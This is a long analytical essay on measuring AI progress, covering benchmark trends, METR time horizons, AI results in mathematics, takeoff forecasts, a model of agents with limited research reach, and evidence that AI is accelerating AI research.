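Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success depends on the difference between them. With a = 1, a model whose ability is 3 units below a question's difficulty has a 5% chance of answering it correctly. As ability rises in equal steps of 2 units, the chance rises to 27%, 73% and 95%. Scores on a single test can therefore rise from near zero to near perfect while ability improves at a constant rate.

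The main index has no maximum, and Epoch AI set its arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

The jumps in the published scores are also very small compared with those in ships and explosives. When reasoning models arrived, their trend line started about 4.7 points above the older one, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points higher than o1-mini, which is about five months of progress at the new rate. From then until June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress.

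The latest results are less regular. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, up from a previous record of 169. Globaia, a dashboard based on Epoch AI's data, shows that the record has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4. The trend predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1, so the new score was about five months ahead of the trend but just within the range. Within about a week, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

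With that much scatter, the index should show a jump of a year or more, but it would probably miss one of four months. It can also miss a large jump in an ability that few of its tests measure. A highly specialized model may score low despite being excellent at its specialty.

Even when the index rises faster, a jump is hard to distinguish from a steeper trend. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis found that reasoning models brought both a jump and a steeper trend, but some smoothly accelerating curves predicted later models' scores nearly as well as two separate trends did.

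The same problem came up in November, when METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to study how fast the company's models were improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos, Anthropic's largest line of models, with no other change in the rate of progress. Adding the company's internal models suggests that progress became about 1.9 times as fast. Someone posting as dprkay redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep. Outsiders can't easily settle this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

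### METR's time horizons

METR measures ability in human working time, a unit that is easier to picture. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software and research, and record or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They then fit an S-curve to an AI's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI's time horizon, the amount of human work it can replace half the time. METR (2026) has stressed that the horizon isn't how long an AI can work on its own, since the AI usually finishes much faster than a person.

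Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an early version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. Horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 131 days for models since 2023.

In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

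This trend has no obvious break, but the measure is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top is 13 times the bottom, or almost four doublings, so the uncertainty about one model spans more than a year of progress. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to fail on the same tasks.

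The range is so wide because the best models could already do nearly all the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those and estimated the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and the suite contained only five tasks that long. If that model had been ten times better, the suite could hardly have measured the difference. The November update added much longer tasks partly for this reason.

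The choice of tasks and statistics also affects the results. When METR revised its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. The growth rate seems more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that no variation of the analysis changes the doubling time by more than 10%, but that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

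A more basic problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, takes much more improvement.

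Between early 2023 and early 2025, the best models passed through the easy stretch, so some of the apparent speedup in those years may come from the units. If so, progress in ability was smoother than it looks on the chart, and the more recent doublings are more impressive. Much as Schaeffer and colleagues argued about harsh scoring, the shape of the curve depends partly on what the researchers chose to count.

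### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is a good place to look for a threshold, because people and software can check the answers and mathematicians know roughly how hard many of the problems are. AI has also moved from school competition problems to famous open problems in little more than two years.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, scoring one point below the gold-medal threshold. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants have nine hours in total.

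A year later, an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard under exam conditions. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the model read the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and had no tools or internet access. It was a general reasoning model rather than one built for the contest. Google DeepMind reached the same standard that month.

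The next gains came in research, beginning with its easiest parts. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open questions, some profound and some that few people had tried. In early 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Cunningham and Shetty, said that AI had helped to solve fifty-odd of these problems, that about six hundred remained, and that AI was very good at working through the long tail and solving the easiest. Tao compared the tools to machines that can jump two meters high, higher than any person, and so reach the tops of the lowest walls. But he said they "either succeed or they fail" and had been very poor at making partial progress.

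The models improved far more than Tao expected. He had guessed that their next big advance would let them solve a few more problems. The best models scored below 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished problems, when Epoch AI introduced it in late 2024. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), reports that models reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of that year.

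On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about how hard other problems are. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November after more than 160 years of attempts.

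These stages look quite different next to the index.

| Date | What AI had done in mathematics | Best public score on the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Olympiad silver, with up to three days for a problem | 130 |
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold in exam time | 147.5 |
| Early April 2026 | Fifty-odd of the easier Erdős problems | 158.6 |
| November 2026 | Proofs of several famous conjectures | 174 |

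On one reading, ability rose quickly, but every intermediate system was visible. The silver-medal system was slower, clumsier and more dependent on people than the one that won gold, as Christiano's argument predicts. AI systems solved minor open problems before major ones. The scores in the table rise by about 17, 11 and 15 points, so no stage needed an exceptional gain in general ability. Two companies also reached similar results at about the same time. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 16, ten days before OpenAI released its version. If one company's secret insight had caused the leap, its rival probably wouldn't have been so close.

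The other reading is that AI crossed a threshold in about six months. In April, mathematicians found AI useful mainly for questions that few of them had tried hard to answer. By the end of November, it had settled some of the questions they cared about most. Research mathematics had changed very little over the 11 points before April, but was transformed over the next 15. The smooth line on the chart would have been little help to someone planning for AI's effects on mathematics.

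These readings are compatible if AI's ability rose steadily and many famous problems are of similar difficulty. Suppose ten conjectures each need an AI that scores somewhere between 166 and 174 on the index. At 14 points a year, AI would solve none of them for years and then all ten within seven months. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts roughly the same pattern. In that model, each new generation of AI quickly picks all the apples within its reach and then stalls, although frequent releases can make the total appear to rise smoothly.

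The timing of announcements also made the progress seem sudden. OpenAI published large batches of results on October 6 and November 24, and both companies used models that the public didn't have. An OpenAI employee would have seen a more gradual change than a mathematician reading the news. The scores in the table are for public models, so they may understate how much ability the last stage required.

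AI's abilities rose through a visible series of stages, so this wasn't a jump in AI Impacts' sense. But most mathematicians had only a few months to get used to each stage.

### Scoring the forecasts of 2021

In a November 2021 exchange, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms of their bet. According to a comment on that post, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

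Yudkowsky therefore did slightly better. Both had thought gold unlikely, but he gave it twice the probability Christiano did, which is one bit of evidence in his favor. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities for that outcome, 92% and 84%, were so close. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem under the same conditions. The 2025 gold-level systems solved five of the six problems and missed the last, so he was right to think this unlikely.

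Christiano had said in advance that an AI gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, or somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. He also said the bet had little to do with the larger dispute, because in early 2022 few people worked on AI for proving theorems and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. A surprise there would therefore be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.

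By 2025, the field was no longer small. The gold-level results came a year after a near miss, from two of the richest AI companies, which used variations on the same methods as everyone else. They are strong evidence that progress can be faster than well-informed people expect, but only weak evidence for a jump. Christiano's forecast that coding assistants would start out crappy and slowly improve has done better, and it is closer to what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

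Christiano later proposed using AI revenue as evidence about takeoff speed, and that revenue has since grown. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. By Christiano's calculation, that is enough to shift the odds toward a slow takeoff by a factor of three.

Byrnes rejected the calculation as a whole and also objected to the low end of its range. The translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s, so hardly anyone could have expected AI's revenue before takeoff to peak below $1 billion. If the range starts at $1 billion and still ends at $10 trillion, revenue of $100 billion rules out half of it, and the odds shift by a factor of two.

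Revenue growth can also count only against a fast takeoff, as Christiano accepted. Similarly, if one person expects the world to end on a known date and another expects it to end at some random time before then, each day the world survives is evidence for the first view. That is a fair defense of the method. But revenue measures how useful weaker systems are, and is very weak evidence of how large the step from the last of them to AGI will be. Byrnes could accept that language models will become as important as the internet and still expect a different kind of AI to overtake them within two years.

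### Uneven systems as intermediate systems

Today's AI systems clearly fit the definition of intermediate systems, so the weak reading of the five-step argument's conclusion is even more obviously true than it was in early 2026. But they are much more uneven in ability than the slightly worse AGI that Christiano described. The current generation of AI proves famous conjectures but does badly at some ordinary professional work. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

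Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and much of it cannot be checked automatically.

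This unevenness makes it harder to tell how far away AGI is. If judgment improves gradually, as coding did, people will see many more intermediate systems, each useful for a wider range of work. But judgment could also be the last part that AGI needs, as in case C. AI systems already exceed most experts in some fields, so even a modest advance that gave them good judgment as well would be a large step, with much larger effects than it would have had in 2023.

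METR's result is compatible with each of these possibilities, because "none useful" is an all-or-nothing score, like the one for three-digit sums. It would be the same whether the designs were hopeless or nearly good enough. Graded scores for several generations of models would show whether their judgment has been improving all along.

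## What changes when AI systems do the research

AI research includes both work that a computer can check, such as making a training run faster, and work that takes judgment, such as choosing which unfamiliar idea is worth a year of effort. If AI can do only the checkable work, it will use up the easy improvements quickly and people will still set the pace for the rest. If it can do both, progress will depend much less on how fast people work, and each system before AGI could be out of date within weeks.

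### An agent with limited reach

When people do all the picking in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, every improvement is equally hard to find. AI agents are different because they have a limited reach, which is the difficulty of the hardest improvement an agent can find without human help. Below that height they pick much faster than people for the same money, and above it they find nothing. The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

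share remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of all improvements that agents can find. The amounts spent on people and agents are x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find the remaining improvements per unit of spending. The first term covers the low improvements, which both can find, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can find.

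Suppose λ is 0.6, r_H is 0.1, r_A is 1, and nobody has started. One unit spent on people finds about 10% of all the improvements. The same unit spent on agents finds 38%, but a second finds only 14% and a third 5%. People soon become the better buy. Setting the two marginal returns equal gives the spending on agents at which a company should switch:

(1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)] = ln(13.5) ≈ 2.6 units

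At that point, 44% of the improvements remain. If the company had spent the 2.6 units on people instead, 77% would remain, and people would need about 8.1 units to match the agents. But doubling the spending on agents would only reduce the remainder to 40%, and spending more than that would not reduce it further because, as Cunningham and Shetty put it, nobody can get two weeks of work by running a one-week agent twice.

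A better model raises the limit. The table keeps both rates the same and starts each agent on an untouched tree.

| Agents' reach (λ) | Spending on agents before switching to people | Improvements left | Left if people had spent the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.6 units | 44% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 3.6 units | 22% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 4.4 units | 11% | 64% |

If the weaker agent has found what it can, the one with a reach of 0.8 needs only about 2.4 more units to cut the share left to find from 44% to 22%. People would need almost 7 units to halve it. The agents then stall, while people keep finding about 10% of the remainder with each unit, as before.

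Companies release models so often that total progress may still look smooth. In the table, each new agent halves what the last one left, so a release every six months would look like steady exponential progress to anyone who checked once a year. Cunningham and Shetty give two more reasons for smoothness that their equation leaves out. People's discoveries open up new work for agents, and AI helps people with research that it can't do alone.

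When an AI agent does the research, an improvement is low-hanging if it is easy for the agent, even if it is hard for people. This complicates the low-hanging-fruit model, which assumes a single order of difficulty. Agents might quickly find things that people have missed for years, so a field that looks exhausted could still have easy gains. The number of these gains probably varies by type of work. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents can find much of what remains in prompting and in the software around a model, where tests are cheap. They expect agents to find less in pretraining, where it can take a long and expensive run to learn whether a change works at full scale.

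### When progress would sustain itself

In a second version of the model, the improvements are to AI itself, so finding them raises the reach of the next generation:

reach of the next generation = k × (a − a₀)

The total improvements found so far, by people and agents together, is a. The amount that the field needed before it could build a useful agent at all is a₀, and k is how much each further improvement adds to reach. (Cunningham and Shetty write β for k, but it has nothing to do with the β in the research equation.)

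Without further human work, progress sustains itself only if k × f(λ) is greater than 1, where f(λ) is how densely improvements lie at the height agents have just reached. A density of 1 means that raising the agents' reach by 0.1 exposes 10% of everything people could find. Suppose k is 2 and the latest generation raised the agents' reach by 0.05. If the density stays at 0.8, each rise is 1.6 times the one before, so the next three are 0.08, 0.13 and 0.20. If it stays at 0.3, each rise is only 0.6 times the one before, so the next two are 0.03 and 0.018, and reach never gets more than 0.125 above its level before the 0.05 rise.

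This condition is exact only where people have found nothing yet. By Cunningham and Shetty's equations, if people have already found half of the improvements just above the agents' reach, only the other half can add anything new. At a density of 0.8, each rise would then be 0.8 times the last, and the process would die out. What people have already found leaves less for agents to build on, at least until agents can find things that people can't.

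The density of improvements could also change with height. Suppose improvements are sparse just above the reach of today's agents and plentiful further up. The agents' own research would stall, and their reach would rise only as fast as people made progress. Once their reach passed the sparse stretch, the gains from one generation to the next would grow. AI progress could then go from nearly flat to very fast without any key insight, and there would be little warning during the slow years.

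Nobody has measured f or k for AI research. Cunningham and Shetty suggest an equivalent condition that would be easier to check, which is that each doubling of METR's time horizon must make agents good enough at research to more than double the next generation's horizon. Checking this still requires knowing how much of the next generation's improvement came from agents.

### Faster people, more people or limited agents

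In most earlier models, AI either speeds up human researchers by taking over part of their work or already matches them, in which case better software lets a company run more copies. Forethought's model of the software loop is of the second kind. In both kinds, better AI raises the rate of progress, and the rate stays higher. In the apple-picking model, a new agent brings a one-time gain, after which progress returns to its old rate.

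The models differ because the earlier ones describe the state of technology with one number, such as software efficiency. In those models, doubling efficiency through many trivial fixes leaves the same opportunities for further progress as doubling it through one profound idea. Cunningham and Shetty track low and high improvements separately, so further progress depends on which ones have already been made. They also show that human effort in their model can fit the research equation with constant returns, while the returns to agents' effort fall as agents run out of improvements within reach. If that is right, a value of r estimated from human research would overstate what a workforce of agents could do by itself.

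The apple-picking model fits early 2026 better than its rivals do, because agents were making real contributions but could not replace anyone. Its sharp limit on which ideas an agent can reach is probably too strict. A real agent's chance of finding an idea more likely falls gradually as ideas get harder. If so, heavy spending would keep producing a few harder ideas. The model also leaves out the cost of experiments and the work that people and agents do together.

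### What agents had found by April 2026

Cunningham and Shetty's evidence came from problems that experts had already worked on for years. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write programs and build on the best ones, sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, according to Google figures quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

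In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a program that trains a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training roughly 11% more efficient. Karpathy had tuned the program by hand and missed all of them. But most of the changes adjusted existing settings, and some only altered the random starting point. Karpathy called the improvements real but not yet novel research, and found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

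By April 2026, four records in the nanoGPT speedrun credited an AI system along with a person. One, from the company Hiverge, replaced slow loops with library calls and gained about 1.2%. Another combined two operations on the chip and gained about 0.9%. A third system, Station, found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had overlooked for months.

METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate in depth, and all four imported or adapted an existing idea. This is only weak evidence of limited reach, because people's recent records weren't very different. Only a third of the records since January 2025 rested on ideas invented in the contest, so four drawn at random would include no such idea about one time in five. METR also didn't know how many failed attempts preceded the successes, what they had cost or how much the human partners had guided them.

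In one place, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's work on such problems is worth about a week of professional labor, and in another, about a month, so the estimate is rough.

### Measuring reach in dollars

In July, METR (2026) turned the apple-picking model into a test. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people and agents would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value on budgets smaller than this, while people are better value on larger ones. In the worked example with a reach of 0.6, the horizon is about 9.2 units.

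METR tested AI agents on the nanoGPT speedrun. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each further 1% gain took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. METR then started six agents from the March 2026 version of the program, with continuous access to four groups of chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains.

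The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, that buys at most about 20 hours of human work, which is closer to Cunningham and Shetty's week than to their month. These amounts were tiny compared with what people had already put into the contest, and METR concluded that agents working alone weren't having a dramatic effect there.

However, the test may have understated the agents' abilities because the starting program already included improvements found by AI. In the worked example, once one agent has used its 2.6 units, an identical second agent has a horizon of zero because the first has already taken most of what it could find. METR also used an inefficient setup, in which experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though it thought a cheaper one would change the horizons only a little.

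If agents become as good as people at every budget, the two curves will never cross, so the measure will stop working. If the same were true for every part of AI research and not just for one contest, the research would be fully automated by many definitions.

### Whether agents have reached deeper ideas

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports larger tests on a related contest, the optimizer track of the speedrun. Entrants try to reach a fixed score in as few training steps as possible, and may change only how the model learns and some of its settings. Two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The better one, using Claude Opus 4.7, reached the score in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

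By August, the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps, well below anything an agent had achieved. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models over 153 runs. It measures how much of the gap between a starting point of 3,290 steps and that record each model closed. These are four of the results.

| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Agent time | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
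| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |

Some of Fable 5's lead comes from running longer, since it was only slightly ahead of Opus 5 after a day. But Opus 5 got more than twice as far as Opus 4.8 on the first day, so newer models clearly do better. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and about 37 a day afterward. This looks like the fast start of the apple-picking model, but progress didn't stall completely. People's progress on a fixed problem also slows down. Closing a gap that people have already closed is also easier than going beyond it, especially if an agent has seen some of the winning methods.

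The public record as a whole showed much less change. In August, METR looked for faster progress in seven long-running optimization problems, including the speedrun, chess software and data compression, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. The chess program Stockfish had been improving by about 50 rating points a year since 2013. Its developers credited a language model in only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle," because a fairly simple AI system had improved on the best known solutions to all five problems its builders tried in January.

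Over the same period, discoveries of security flaws rose sharply. The encryption library OpenSSL disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. People may have spent far more on using AI to look for flaws than to speed up chess programs, or flaws may be easier for AI to find than speedups. METR also considers it plausible that AI companies keep their best efficiency gains secret. Anthropic limits how much Fable 5 will help with developing advanced language models, so public contests may not show what Anthropic's own researchers can do.

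Agents have gone further in mathematics. METR counts three problems from well-known lists that people solved with AI's help in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial functions can be reversed, which was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of eighteen problems for the next century. A person working with Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions.

A problem that mathematicians had singled out decades earlier is hardly low-hanging fruit, but solving it doesn't show that agents can find equally deep improvements to AI. A counterexample is usually easy to check, while testing a new training method may require an expensive run. Agents could therefore get much further in mathematics than in AI research, even if the ideas are equally hard for people to find.

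### Faster progress inside Anthropic

The best evidence on AI research itself comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. AP (2026) reported METR's finding in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

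The size of the speedup is uncertain. Lorica puts it between 1.1 and 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the tests, and at 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic also redacted information, telling METR that it did so to avoid speeding up other developers. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether its agents have found deep ideas or just many shallow ones.

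Even so, the finding was a surprise. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

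If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in two steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If software supplied half of it before and computing power grows no faster now, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labor and experiments matter equally, tripling software progress on the same computers takes about nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times.

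Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the low-hanging fruit faster. If each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, the workforce must double every year to sustain one doubling a year, and quadruple every year to sustain two. If hiring still only doubles the workforce each year, AI's help must also double every year to maintain the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure, though people have often misjudged how much AI helps them.

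METR's finding is therefore somewhat relevant to reach. A single generation of agents with a fixed reach would produce a burst of progress that then faded. If AI caused most of the speedup and the faster pace continued for months, new agents must have kept finding things that earlier ones couldn't, or people must have kept opening up new work for them. But Anthropic released several generations of models during the year, so a series of closely spaced bursts would look the same as a lasting acceleration. The difference would show only if the models stopped improving for a while.

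### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for more than a year that AI's weakness at learning on the job would limit its usefulness. In early 2026, he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

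METR's finding was one of his reasons. Another was that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. In the apple-picking model, a company stops spending on agents once they have found nearly everything within reach, so the increase suggests the researchers kept finding useful work for them. However, these figures measure agent use rather than research results, and they cover only the top tenth of users.

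Patel's main reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. Critics point out that AI is much better at settling well-defined questions than at asking profound new ones. He accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them. AI companies mostly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. He describes much of their research as low-hanging fruit for a system that is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many fields.

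Limited reach restricts how difficult an agent's discoveries can be, but not how much they add. Patel's example is the transformer. A friend who works in AI told him that researchers could have invented it two years earlier from ideas they already had. If so, an agent doesn't need unusually long reach to find something very large. The nanoGPT speedrun also supports this, since most of its early speedup came from shallow and moderate ideas.

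One critic objected that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can pursue without cheating. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good measures already exist, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. It adds that better training data has come mainly from better filtering and AI-generated text, both jobs for AI researchers rather than experts in other fields.

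An AI agent that pursued only better text prediction would have seen no reason to develop OpenAI's first reasoning model, which by Kaplan's figures predicted text only about as well as GPT-4o. Using several measures would make it less likely that the agent overlooked such an advance, but someone still has to notice when none of them captures something important.

Patel expects intermediate systems to exist but to be superseded quickly. He thinks automated research could produce as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. At that rate, a model that would have been the best available for six months would be the best for only one month.

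### Erdil's slower forecast

Two weeks later, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a slower forecast in a conversation with Kokotajlo (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he put the chance of a software-only takeoff within three years at 10% to 20%. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects faster research to remove AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for enormous amounts of data.

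Erdil thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to make it likely that a feedback loop with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data could continue through many orders of magnitude and pack ten years of progress into six months.

In the apple-picking model, such a loop needs improvements to stay dense over a very long stretch of the tree. METR's finding at Anthropic covers about one year, so it provides little evidence about what lies above the stretch that agents have just climbed. Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR (2026), list several ways an acceleration could stall. Data or experiments could run short, or agents could get better at research without getting better at much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these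 overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much an increase in AI's abilities speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is close to asking what k and f are.

Neither forecast depends on a jump in ability. Patel and Kokotajlo expect agents to pass through the remaining levels of ability within a few years at most. Under Erdil's median forecast, people would have more than a decade with AI that does a large and growing part of the research but still needs them for the rest.
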